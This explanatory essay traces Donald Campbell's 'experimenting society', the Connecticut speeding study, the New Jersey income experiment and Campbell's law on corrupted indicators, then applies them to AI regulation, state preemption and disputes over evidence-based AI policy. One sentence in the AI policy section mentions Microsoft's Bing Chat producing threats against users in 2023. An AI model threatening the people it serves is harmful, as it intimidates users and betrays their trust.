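# Donald Campbell's experimenting society as a model for adaptive AI regulation

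## Campbell's 1969 proposal to run reforms as experiments

Donald T. Campbell (1916–1996) was an American psychologist who spent most of his career at Northwestern University. His obituary from the Association for Psychological Science, *Donald T. Campbell Social Psychologist and Scholar (1916-1996)*, describes him as known throughout the social sciences for his work on method. Much of that work concerned how to tell whether a policy caused the change that followed it. In 1969 he proposed that governments treat each reform as an experiment, and he later called a country that did this an "experimenting society."

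People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face the situation Campbell described, since they must act before anyone knows what a rule will do. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends that rules for new technologies, including AI, be adaptive by default, meaning designed from the start to be revised as evidence comes in. This approach resembles Campbell's. His influence is documented in a related field, the testing of AI's effects on its users, where *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) bases its 33 guidelines on a framework of validity that he helped to write.

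### Why reforms went unevaluated

Campbell published *Reforms as Experiments* in 1969, when the United States had just passed the first wave of President Lyndon Johnson's "Great Society" social programs. Some of those laws provided for evaluation. Campbell wrote that most programs ended with "no interpretable evaluation", meaning that nobody could tell from the evidence whether they had done any good. He therefore rejected the belief, held by many people, that the country already kept the programs that worked and dropped the ones that failed.

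Part of the trouble was technical, but Campbell thought politics was often enough to explain it. Reformers get a program adopted by promising that it will work, but they usually receive too little money and power to keep that promise. An honest evaluation will therefore probably disappoint, so a sensible official prefers vague evidence that can be read favorably. Campbell later called this the overadvocacy trap in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, which he wrote in 1971 and published in 1991. Officials also feared evaluation because data on a program reveal how well its managers do their jobs. Campbell wanted a moratorium on research that grades individual administrators, because he expected them to sabotage any measurement that threatened them. His evidence on this point was thin. By his own account, he relied on recurring anecdotes about officials trying to suppress unwelcome findings.

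Campbell's remedy was for politicians to emphasize the seriousness of a problem rather than the certainty of one answer to it. His imagined official announces, "We propose to initiate Policy A on an experimental basis," and promises that the government will shift to Policy B if there is no significant improvement after five years. The official has staked a reputation on continuing to work on the problem, so no one loses a job if Policy A fails. For this to work, Policy B must be a plausible alternative that the same official could support in good conscience, and it must be ready before the results of Policy A come in.

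Voters and opponents might not forgive a politician whose reform failed, even one who had taken this stance. Campbell named nobody who had taken it and survived a failure. He found hope in the cost-of-living and unemployment figures, which American administrations had kept publishing even when the numbers embarrassed them. Their publication shows that a government can tolerate bad news about the economy, but not that it can tolerate bad news about its own favorite reform. Five years is also longer than many officials stay in office, so the person who promised Policy B may not be there to deliver it. Campbell conceded that the political predicament might permanently rule out a truly experimental approach.

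### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

A willing official still needs a way to find out whether Policy A worked. The best way is a true experiment, which randomly assigns people to receive the treatment or serve as the comparison. But governments mostly change the rules for everyone at once, so Campbell devoted most of his article to quasi-experiments, which lack random assignment and require the investigator to rule out other explanations one by one. He called the known sources of error threats to validity. He listed nine that can make a study show an effect that does not exist and six that can keep a real effect from recurring elsewhere.

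(The word "experiment" invites confusion. It can mean a new program or a controlled test, as Freeman and Rossi observed in *Social Experiments* (1981), and they cited Campbell in support of the view that a social experiment needs both.)

Campbell's main example came from road safety. In 1955 traffic accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut, a record for the decade. On December 23, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose his license, for thirty days on a first offense, sixty on a second and indefinitely on a third. Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross reported in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968) that Ribicoff, who appointed the local judges, enforced the policy by threatening not to reappoint lenient ones. In the first half of 1956 the state suspended 5,398 licenses for speeding, compared with 231 in the same months of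 1955. Deaths for the year fell to 284, and Ribicoff claimed that the policy had saved 40 lives, a 12.3% reduction.

Campbell first considered whether that decline could have been caused by other events of the same year, which he called history. For example, 1956 might have been unusually dry, or more drivers might have bought seat belts. He advised checking weather records and seat-belt sales before rejecting the evidence. Campbell and Ross considered the weather and the safety of new cars, judged neither a likely explanation, and had not come across a more likely one, but they published no figures to settle the matter.

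The drop in deaths could also have been part of an existing trend. Deaths per mile driven had been declining for years, presumably because of better roads and medical care. Comparing only two years cannot separate the effect of a crackdown from such a decline, but a longer series can. Campbell and Ross plotted every year from 1951 to 1959 and found that deaths in Connecticut rose unevenly until 1955 and fell every year afterwards, so the drop in 1956 did not simply continue an earlier one.

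The same plot gave the governor's claim less support on instability, because traffic deaths vary from year to year even without any intervention. Taken alone, the 1956 drop looks like more of this variation. It was the largest drop of the period, but only trivially larger than those of 1952, 1954 and 1958, and it was less than half the size of the 1955 rise.

The threat that Campbell considered the most common form of self-deception in the literature on reform was regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme reading to be followed by a more ordinary one. Governors crack down after terrible years, seldom after average ones. The next year will therefore probably look better whatever they do. A hypothetical example gives an idea of the size of the illusion. Suppose that the underlying trend was level at 284 deaths, so that 1955 stood 40 above it, and suppose that half of such an excess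 normally persists into the following year. Then

expected deaths in 1956 = 284 + (0.5 × 40) = 304,

which is a fall of 20 with no crackdown at all. A governor who claims 40 lives has claimed 20 too many, and the weather, safer cars and plain luck still compete with his policy for the other 20.

The result depends on how much of an excess persists. Campbell said that one could in principle calculate this from the series, but that his own was too short. In *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* (1968), the statistician Gene Glass tested the monthly figures. On his best estimate, only about 1% of a random shock to Connecticut's monthly death rate carried over into later months. If the yearly totals behaved in the same way, almost the whole excess in the example would have disappeared without the crackdown, which would account for almost all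 of the 40 lives the governor said it had saved.

Regression can explain why an unusual excess disappears once, but not why a fall continues for years. To assess a continuing fall, Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut's deaths per 100,000 people with those of New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Campbell used the term "control series" for a comparison of one measure over many years between a place that changed its policy and similar places that did not.

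In 1956, deaths fell in all five states, and they fell further in Rhode Island than in Connecticut, which Campbell and Ross called a striking argument against any effect of the crackdown. But over the next three years, Connecticut's rate kept falling while Rhode Island's climbed, and the gap between Connecticut and the other four states taken together widened each year. The comparison may even understate the crackdown's effect, since drivers who slowed down in Connecticut may also have slowed down across the border.

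Glass tested the change statistically, using deaths per 100 million miles driven with the seasonal pattern removed. The result for Connecticut alone was inconclusive. Relative to the average shift in the other four states, Connecticut's rate fell by 0.408, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance 6.5% of the time if the true difference were zero. Only 0.152 of that gap came from Connecticut's own fall. The rest came from upward shifts in other states, especially Massachusetts. Glass did not correct for regression to the mean because he did not see how to.

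In 1968 Campbell and Ross reported a sustained fall in deaths but "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused it. A year later, mainly because of the data for 1957 to 1959, Campbell was willing to conclude that the crackdown had had some effect beyond regression. He also described Glass's test of Connecticut alone as statistically significant, which overstated Glass's finding. The more cautious 1968 conclusion fits the evidence better, but the widening gap is still evidence of a kind that the governor's two numbers could not provide.

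Campbell was willing to draw conclusions because he held that a rival explanation counts against a study only if it is plausible, not merely possible. Under this rule about the burden of proof, a critic who suspects that something else happened in Connecticut after 1956 has to say what it was. The rule keeps governments from discarding every imperfect piece of evidence, but the conclusions last only until somebody thinks of a better rival explanation.

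The records also showed side effects. Before the crackdown, almost nobody in Connecticut had a license suspended for driving while already under suspension. Afterwards, such cases made up about 4 to 6% of all suspensions, probably because people in a spread-out state could not manage without a car. Courts also acquitted a larger share of accused speeders, though that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

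### What each design requires of an administrator

Campbell arranged his designs from weak ones that almost any government can use to strong ones that need planning. The weakest, the interrupted time series, is the Connecticut study without the comparison to other states. It needs years of consistently kept records and an abrupt change, because nobody can distinguish the effects of a gradual reform from those of other slow changes. Campbell also advised officials to work on chronic problems and, if a bad year had prompted the reform, to wait a year or two before starting it. Politicians would find that hard to do during a public alarm. A legislature that passes an AI rule after an unusually bad run of incidents will have the same problem as Ribicoff, because incidents would probably have fallen without the rule.

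A control series adds comparable figures from similar places that keep the old policy. It accounts for influences that all the places share, such as weather or safer cars. It works less well when the places were already on different trends, so Campbell wanted many years of data from before the change rather than a single reading.

When there isn't enough of a benefit for everyone, an official can measure its effect with regression discontinuity. Campbell's example was a job-training program with more applicants than places. The agency ranks applicants by family income and admits everyone below a fixed line. Two years later, an analyst plots each person's earnings, taken from tax records, against the family income that decided admission. The plot slopes upward because richer applicants would probably earn more anyway. But applicants just below the line hardly differ from those just above it,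 so if training works, the plot will show a jump at the line, with higher earnings just below it. The size of the jump measures the effect, and a difference in slope alone does not count as evidence of one.

In this design, officials must keep the cutoff sharp and follow up rejected applicants as carefully as accepted ones. Campbell remarked that even ratings based on nepotism and superstition would serve, provided that they were numerical and officials stuck to them. If political patronage forces some exceptions, the analyst should label those cases and leave them out. A blurred cutoff invalidates the comparison, because admitting promising people from the wrong side of it makes the program appear beneficial even when it isn't. Even with a sharp cutoff, the results apply only to people near it, so a study of applicants at the margin of poverty provides little evidence about the very poorest.

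Randomization is stronger than all of these, and Campbell thought it far more feasible than politicians assumed. When a good is scarce, a lottery is a fair way to distribute it. He cited the trials of the Salk polio vaccine, in which some children received an inert injection when most children had to go without the vaccine anyway. For a pilot project, he suggested letting the usual lobbying decide which areas were eligible and then drawing lots in public within matched pairs. A government that plans to introduce a reform everywhere but cannot do so all at once can draw lots for the order in which places receive it. The later places then serve as a comparison group for the earlier ones.

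Campbell acknowledged in his 1971 paper that staged introduction captures only people's first reactions to a new policy, before they have learned to exploit or evade it. Lotteries become harder to run once a program is established because, as Freeman and Rossi noted, withholding a service from people entitled to it is often illegal.

### Differing state laws as a source of comparisons

The Connecticut study was possible because states set their own penalties for speeding. If Congress had imposed the same penalties everywhere in December 1955, Rhode Island could not have served as a comparison. Campbell cited other studies that depended on states changing their laws at different times, including studies of how compulsory arbitration affects strikes and how price affects liquor sales. He called this diversity in state laws "wasteful and unjust", but he wanted researchers to use it while it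 lasted, and he warned that uniform central control could reduce the chances of testing policy against reality.

This issue has come up in American AI law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later bills have overtaken that draft, but the dispute continues. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to override the states since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

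Campbell's argument shows one drawback of such an override, the loss of comparison states, but does not settle whether the override is worthwhile. Differing state laws are also not yet experiments. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that AI laws should expire on a set date unless legislators renew them, after independent evaluators have judged them by criteria fixed in advance. Only then, he writes, would states "actually be conducting experiments". He does not cite Campbell, but his reasoning is much the same. The spillover across Connecticut's borders would be stronger with AI, because a company that changes its product nationwide to satisfy one state's law also changes it in the comparison states.

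Comparisons could come from state autonomy, but Campbell put more weight on another recommendation, that a central government should deliberately vary how it carries out its own reforms. Planned variation, which a single national law could allow, would make for better experiments than accidental variation.

### Rigged evaluations and changed records

None of these designs helps an official who cannot risk a bad result. Campbell offered such "trapped administrators" satirical advice. They should start in the very worst year and the very worst place, so that regression to the mean will look like improvement. They should collect testimonials, preferably signed ones that clients hand directly to staff who will still have influence over their lives. For a training program, they should compare the people who finished with the people who dropped out, since finishing selects for determination and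 a stable family, and exclude any dropouts who left because they had found a job. Readers of published evaluations can check for each of these tricks.

Honest reformers can also produce a false result by improving the records. When Orlando Wilson took over and reorganized the Chicago police, reported thefts of less than $50 rose sharply because he had improved the record-keeping, and he had predicted the increase. Anyone judging him by that figure alone would have concluded that his reforms had caused a wave of petty crime. Campbell noticed that the earlier figures lacked the upward trend one would expect, a sign that many complaints had never been recorded. Campbell and Ross mention a similar case from Prussia, where recorded suicides rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over counting them from the local police.

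Campbell generally advised keeping a partly faulty measure to preserve comparability with the past, but he accepted that Wilson had no choice but to replace the old system. Under that system, resentful patrolmen could have manufactured a crime wave by recording complaints they had been ignoring. Murders, which are harder to omit from the records, hardly changed. Campbell expected that when governments publicly used a figure to judge success, political motives would change how officials recorded it, an early form of what people now call Campbell's law. As a safeguard, he proposed using several measures with different faults, letting the opposition add its own indicators, and having both parties audit the records as they would audit votes.

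## The experimenting society and Campbell's law, 1971 to 1976

In 1969 Campbell explained how an official could test a single reform. Two years later, in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, he described a whole country that tested its reforms this way. He knew of no such country, but he saw political forces pushing toward one in several places, including Finland, Chile, Czechoslovakia and the United States. He asked a few social scientists to start working on the problems such a country would face.

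### The society Campbell described

The experimenting society would be active, trying out programs rather than commissioning more long studies of a problem. It would also be honest, with governments publishing their failures. Campbell expected the freedom to be honest to be one of the strongest attractions for civil servants on both sides of the Iron Curtain. He had visited Prague in October 1968, after the Soviet-led occupation had cut short the Czechoslovak reforms. The people he met admitted that the economic changes had been too brief to achieve anything, but they had immediately enjoyed hearing reporters and politicians say what they believed.

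Campbell used "nondogmatic" to mean that the society would state its goals and methods but would not defend them against contrary evidence. He contrasted this with an older kind of "scientific" planning, in which planners take a theory as proven, design a program from it and never use the program's results to check the theory. He thought Marxist governments were prone to this, as were Western economists and industrial planners.

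An accountable government would have to open its records so that outsiders could redo the analysis, publish their disagreements, propose rival experiments and, if necessary, sue. Decentralization would let different regions try different solutions and retest whatever they copied from each other. Participation would be voluntary wherever the common good allowed.

Campbell called the experimenting society a "method ideology" because it concerned how to test political and economic arrangements rather than which ones to adopt. He thought it could grow out of either communism or capitalism, though he saw obstacles in both. Communist governments used the doctrine of a transitional dictatorship to justify intolerance of criticism, and under capitalism wealth gave some people's preferences far more weight than others'. He admitted that the label was too simple, since such an open society would rule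 out many forms of government.

### Reporting results without choosing policy

In this society, politicians would still choose programs by mostly unscientific means. The methodologist's job would be "to say what has been done", meaning whether a program had achieved its goals and what damage it had caused. Campbell did not think social scientists knew enough to do more. They had no theories that predicted precisely across different settings, so an experienced administrator's guess was likely to be about as good as a scholar's. Scholars who advised governments with great assurance fell into the overadvocacy trap themselves, and lost interest in what happened when officials followed their advice.

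Campbell conceded that he had drawn too sharp a line between reporting and advising. Social scientists would still help to design programs, and demanding hard evaluation is itself a recommendation about how to govern. The choice of what to measure also affects how a program is judged. He wanted the list of things worth measuring to come from interviews with citizens and from critiques by humanists as well as social scientists.

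Somebody must then weigh the results, because a large experiment produces many imperfect measures and some will conflict. A training program might raise earnings but also break up marriages. Campbell rejected the idea of a board of experts judging such results, calling it a "social science priesthood", because it would hide from the public how ambiguous the evidence was, and because the questions dividing the experts would often matter vitally to legislators and voters. He suggested instead that each legislator appoint an expert deputy. The deputies would debate and vote, and the legislators would see the result and the main points of dispute before making the decision. That keeps power with elected people, though they might well pick deputies who already agreed with them.

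### Consent and conviction

Random assignment is hard to reconcile with a voluntary society. Janousek, writing from a humanist socialist standpoint, objected in 1970 that randomly assigning people to treatments makes them subjects, both of an experiment and of a ruler, when they ought to be directing their own society. Campbell accepted much of this. He noted that true experiments work best where investigators have the most arbitrary control over people, as in prisons and armies. He therefore proposed that policy experiments use no procedure that would be unacceptable in ordinary government, even if this meant researchers had to accept weaker evidence.

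One way to respect this rule is to randomize invitations. In a study of American juvenile courts, the researcher Vaughan Stapleton offered the services of a lawyer to a random sample of arrested juveniles, and 60% accepted. It would be misleading to compare those who accepted with those who never got an offer, because people who accept help differ from people who refuse it. The fair comparison is between everyone invited and everyone not invited, but it dilutes the effect. Suppose that a lawyer raises the chance of going free by 10 percentage points for those who accept, and that an invitation alone does nothing. Then

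difference between invited and uninvited groups = 0.60 × 10 = 6 points.

If only 10% accepted, the difference would be a single point, which most studies would miss.

Alternatively, researchers can explain the experiment to volunteers and enroll only those who agree to take whichever treatment they draw. Everyone then consents, but people who lose the draw know what they missed, and those who win know that researchers are watching them. Campbell still thought such experiments well worth doing if nothing better was possible.

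These designs address participants' consent better than their control over the experiment. Janousek had suggested that people rotate between the roles of experimenter and subject, which Campbell thought was not obviously feasible but deserved more study. Campbell noted that informed volunteers would suit experiments that the participants had designed themselves. Randomized invitations fall short of his ideal of openness, because he was willing to leave people who were not invited unaware that they had lost a lottery.

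In 1971, Shaver and Staines raised a different difficulty with Campbell's proposal that politicians present Policy A as a trial, with Policy B in reserve. They argued that such a tentative leader would lack the determination a reform needs, and that the effort would be half-hearted as a result. If they were right, the tentativeness that allows an honest test of a program could also cause the program to fail.

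Campbell had no real answer, but he suggested using drug research, which examines how much of a cure comes from the doctor's faith in the medicine, as a model for working out how much an administrator's confidence adds to a program. He had also found faults in the remedy himself, and in 1971 he called it "inadequate". A politician who admits doubt has to compete with rivals who promise certainty, and a corrupt political machine could use the same language to explain away repeated failures. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Campbell repeated the recommendation but acknowledged that the problem remained.

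The 1976 paper also contains a more promising idea, which is to let the staff of a failed program move to another with the same goal. They could then believe in their program without fearing for their budget. But a legislature would have to agree to keep paying people whose last program had failed.

### What the New Jersey experiment left unsettled

An American trial of the negative income tax came close to Campbell's ideal. Under such a tax, the government pays people whose income falls below a set level instead of taxing them. The Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal antipoverty agency, had failed to persuade the president to propose one and decided to collect evidence on whether it was feasible, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978). The main worry was that people would stop working.

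The experiment ran in New Jersey and Pennsylvania from 1968 to 1972. The economist Alicia Munnell counted 1,357 households in it. According to Campbell, about 600 families with a working male head received payments for three years, under eight plans that differed in generosity and in the incentive to earn more. About 600 others received no payments but gave quarterly interviews. The study cost about $8 million, including $5 million for research. Campbell reported that the payments had not reduced the work effort of employed poor people, and he liked to shock audiences by calling the experiment "the greatest example of applied social science since the Russian Revolution".

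Random assignment could not show whether people would behave the same way under a permanent national program. The families receiving payments knew that researchers were watching them, and some had given television interviews. They also lived among equally poor neighbors who got nothing. These conditions gave them a reason to look industrious. They also knew that the payments would stop after three years, so a prudent person would have kept a job. Both problems could lead the experiment to understate how much permanent payments would discourage work.

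Any pilot program, randomized or not, would have had these problems. To avoid them, a government would have to adopt the policy nationally and then evaluate it, perhaps with Canadian cities as a comparison. Campbell doubted that this would happen, because countries lose interest in evaluating a policy once they have chosen it.

Dropout weakened even the comparison within the experiment. Over the three years, 25.3% of the control group left, compared with 6.5% of the group on the best-paid plan. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 80% of the men remaining in each group had jobs at the end. The missing men might all have had jobs, or none of them might. The true rates could then lie anywhere in these ranges:

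control group: from 0.747 × 80 = 59.8% to 59.8 + 25.3 = 85.1%

best-paid group: from 0.935 × 80 = 74.8% to 74.8 + 6.5 = 81.3%

Two groups that look identical could therefore reflect anything from a fall in employment of about 10 points to a rise of about 22. Information about the families from before the experiment would narrow this range, but Campbell warned that the standard statistical adjustments correct too little, and he asked statisticians for better ways to put upper and lower limits on the bias.

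Government earnings records could also have shown what became of the families who left. To protect their privacy, Campbell proposed that researchers send an agency short lists of names under random code letters. The agency would delete one name at random from each list and return only the average, the variance and the number of cases. Researchers could combine these figures to compare the two groups without either side learning the other's data on any individual.

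Analysts also disagreed about the results. Mathematica's *The New Jersey Graduated Work Incentive Experiment* reports no widespread withdrawal from work. The Senate Finance Committee quoted a federal summary that called the changes in labor supply "generally quite small", alongside a reanalysis by John Cogan of the RAND Corporation, who found a large and statistically significant withdrawal among white male heads of household. Campbell's own summary was too definite given this dispute, but the dispute supports his view that outsiders should be able to reanalyze the data from any large trial.

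### Campbell's law

The New Jersey families may have changed their behavior because people were measuring it. People have more reason to do this when their pay, budget or election depends on the measurement. In 1976 Campbell proposed two "pessimistic laws" that he thought applied at least in the United States. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures", and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The two are now known together as Campbell's law. The harms they describe can occur separately, since an indicator can become inaccurate without any change in the work it measures, and that work can get worse even when the indicator is accurate.

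Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) treats Campbell's law as a close and arguably earlier relative of Goodhart's. Goodhart's law originally held that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Campbell's law adds that such use also damages the activity being measured.

Police clearance rates show both kinds of harm. The clearance rate is the proportion of crimes that a department solves, and a low one brings pressure from the public and superiors. The easiest way to raise it is not to record some unsolved complaints. A department that solves 30 of 100 reported crimes has a rate of 30%. If its officers fail to record 40 of the unsolved ones, the rate rises to 50% (30 of 60), although they have solved no more crimes. This is hard to detect because nobody else keeps a record of the complaints.

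Police work itself became corrupted through plea bargaining. Campbell relied on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found that police helped burglars caught in the act get lighter sentences if they confessed to more of the department's unsolved burglaries, because the confessions improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. In those cases the real culprits escaped. A man who confessed to ten burglaries might also serve less time than one who confessed to only one.

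Campbell's clearest example was performance contracting in schools, in which a company teaches a group of students and is paid according to their measured achievement. *Performance Contracting in Education* (Hall and Stucker, 1971) reports that nearly 100 American school districts had tried it in reading and mathematics. In Texarkana, the contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and they taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. This corrupted the indicator, because the scores no longer measured what the children had learned in general. It also corrupted the teaching, because the lessons had become practice for particular questions. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, which was a fair point on a literal reading of the contract.

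Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". He also cited Soviet nail factories, which made the largest nails when planners set targets by weight and the smallest when they set targets by number. Another of his examples was American commanders in Vietnam, who came under pressure to produce enemy bodies to count. These cases show that the corruption occurs, but not how often, or whether it increases steadily as an indicator is used more, as the law's wording implies.

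Campbell came closest to a comparison when he set Chicago's voting figures against its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though it had few safeguards and the vote count had elaborate ones. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. But he considered the cost-of-living index relatively immune to distortion, even though it already influenced decisions. The law therefore seems to describe a strong tendency that some institutions manage to resist, and Campbell wanted researchers to find out how.

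### Safeguards and their costs

An outside evaluator had uncovered the cheating in Texarkana, and in a later trial in Seattle the teachers' union acted as watchdog. Campbell wanted to make such scrutiny routine, but he did not want outsiders to do all the evaluation, because they often lacked firsthand knowledge of a program and got into damaging conflicts with its staff. He preferred to let staff evaluate their own work alongside an external evaluation, or perhaps with an outside audit of their records. When the accounts of staff, clients and neighbors contradicted the statistics, he advised treating the statistics as suspect until someone could explain the difference.

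He also continued to recommend several imperfect indicators instead of one, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this remedy in 1956. Martin summarizes the reasons in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*. People who face several targets have to judge for themselves whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A single weighted score settles that question for them, but when the US Air Force tried one, the results included low morale and antagonism between crews. Ridgway was writing about measures of people's performance, so his objection has less force when researchers use several measures to compare programs and nobody's career depends on the result.

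Campbell also proposed safeguards for after the data were collected. In 1971 he suggested that anyone be able to obtain all the data from a government evaluation, except participants' names, as soon as the official report was ready or a year after collection, whichever came first. He wanted every professional on the research team to be invited to add a dissenting statement. Because dissenters could lose their jobs, he also suggested a year's pay for researchers who were fired, and a government institute with 20 to 50 posts for officials who would write critical reanalyses. He recognized that none of this helps if the original data are false. A reanalysis of the Texarkana scores alone might only have confirmed that they had gone up.

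Campbell proposed splitting a large experiment between two contractors, who would each study the same question with half the sample and make their own decisions about everything else. Agreement between them would be more convincing than one large study, and an error or deliberate bias by either would be easier to spot. He estimated that this would add 25% to 50% to the cost, which would have raised the cost of the New Jersey experiment from $8 million to between $10 million and $12 million. But two contractors with the same financial stake in a test could both teach to the test, so replication works best when neither gains from a particular answer.

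Campbell regarded the corruption his law describes as one of the main problems to solve before evaluation could be meaningful, not as a reason for governments to stop measuring. He expected it to get worse as quantitative evaluation spread, so his own program would add to the pressure on the numbers it needed. According to AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, a summary of a later version of the 1971 essay, he came to oppose using quantitative indicators to control managers, but still supported temporary use of several measures to compare programs. The two uses can easily merge, as they did in Texarkana, where the scores that tested a teaching method also set the teachers' pay.

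Campbell's support for the experimenting society was conditional. In 1971 he asked its methodologists to share their plans with its most articulate and hostile critics, and to be the first to oppose it if they found it unworkable or undesirable. He wrote that as the details became clearer, they would have to keep asking whether they really wanted to advocate "this monster of measurement and experimentation."

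## The case for experimental AI policy and the dispute over evidence

American governments kept running randomized experiments after the New Jersey trial, mostly on social services and criminal justice and rarely on the rules that bind ordinary businesses. In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) proposed testing those rules too. Governments would randomly assign people, companies or whole jurisdictions to different legal rules, and an agency that adopted a rule without such a trial would have to explain why.

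The three law professors' one good example was a trial by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to find out whether its restrictions on short selling, or betting that a share price will fall, did any good. The SEC took an index of about 3,000 stocks, sorted them by exchange and trading volume, and lifted the restrictions for every third one from May 2005 to August 2007, which was close to choosing at random. Short selling was about 8% lower under the restrictions, but the gap between buying and selling prices, a sign of how easily shares trade, was no different. Supporters could still say that the trial had not tested the restrictions' value in a market crash.

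Campbell's influence on this proposal is hard to find. Abramowicz and colleagues trace randomization to the statistician Ronald Fisher and social experiments to the New Jersey trial, and they do not appear to cite Campbell. Some other legal writing on government experiments does cite his *Reforms as Experiments*.

Perault and Woods (2022) made an early case for experimental technology policy in *A Road Map for Tech Policy Experimentation*, which also omits Campbell. They observed that federal rules for technology companies had hardly changed in 20 years, partly, they thought, because each side expected any new law to last a lifetime and fought over it accordingly. They proposed lowering the stakes by trying out new rules for a fixed time. Companies would share enough data for others to judge the results, and in return the government would limit their legal liability. Regulators would assign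 the new rule at random where possible. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could have platforms try different labels for online advertisements and then survey users. Perault and Woods considered the regulatory sandbox a promising way to organize such trials.

Perault and Woods's offer of legal protection resembles Campbell's moratorium on grading individual administrators, since both assume that people will hide data that could hurt them. But Campbell wanted to protect officials' careers, while protecting companies from lawsuits could leave people harmed during an experiment without compensation. Perault and Woods also did not ask for an alternative policy, Campbell's "Policy B", to be ready when the experiment ended. Perault is now head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, which would benefit from limited liability. His position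 is a reason to examine the liability proposal closely, but it doesn't affect the case for random assignment.

### Whether to wait for evidence

A trial lets a government act before it has good evidence, but many supporters of evidence-based AI policy would rather have the evidence first. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University wrote that governments should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

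Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence delays action and makes the evidence harder to get. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to study than others. Researchers can spot a chatbot's openly offensive statements more easily than its subtler biases, for example. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect some problems because nobody has been able to study them.

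Casper and colleagues also compared the calls for evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." The comparison shows that industries can abuse demands for evidence, but not that everyone who demands evidence is doing so. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence on some of the gravest risks from AI is still thin.

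The most useful part of their reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accepted that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they considered it a reason to hurry with process rules, which can supply the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models with the government, requiring independent risk assessments and incident reports, and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they compared six countries and the European Union and found that only the EU required developers to monitor and report on the effects of their systems after release.

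Bommasani's group has since asked governments to require more public disclosure from AI companies, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal action. The two sides therefore agree on many of the next steps. Their main remaining disagreement is over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies may build or sell.

Campbell had worried about the same kind of delay. In the 1971 paper in which he called for far more experiments, he also warned against using "a requirement for hardheaded evaluation as a grounds for inaction or postponement." There was no experimental evidence that the "new math" was better when American schools adopted it, because the existing achievement tests did not suit what it taught. Other programs had aims too broad to test, or would cost more to test than the answer was worth. He did not think these problems counted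 against a new program unless a better alternative was available.

This goes further than Casper and colleagues, because it also covers substantive rules. But Campbell would probably have wanted their process rules evaluated too. They call the downside of requiring companies to register large models practically negligible and argue that registration would help governments monitor the industry, but they offer no data on whether it makes AI safer. A government that followed Campbell could adopt such a rule immediately, but it would plan from the start to measure its effects.

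Experimental AI policy would also have to guard against Campbell's law, since companies have a motive to distort any report that regulators use against them. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers already advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might later read about. They would require documentation and let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. Perault and Woods address the same problem but conclude that companies will share honest data only if it cannot be used to sue or prosecute them. Neither paper tests its proposal. A company can meet a documentation requirement without being candid, and immunity from lawsuits removes one reason to be careful.

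### Trials and the speed of AI

Even a government that acts early may find that its results are out of date when they arrive. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI "time horizons" on its tests, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it, that a model completes half the time. If that rate held, then

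during Campbell's five-year trial: 60 ÷ 3.6 = about 17 doublings

during a six-month trial: 6 ÷ 3.6 = about 1.7 doublings.

Suppose the best model could manage a one-hour task when a trial began. If the trend held, the best model could manage a task of about three hours after six months, and one of about 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work, after five years. This is not a forecast, because the trend may well change before then. But a five-year trial of an AI rule would end under very different conditions from those in which it began.

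If regulators assign a rule at random, better models reach both groups, so the difference between the groups still measures the rule's effect. But the result may not hold for later models. Abramowicz and colleagues expected the findings of a legal experiment to stay useful for a long time if the policy environment did not change radically, and AI does not meet that condition. How much this matters depends on the rule. A duty to report accidents might work in much the same way for better models, whereas a particular safety test could become useless once every model passes it.

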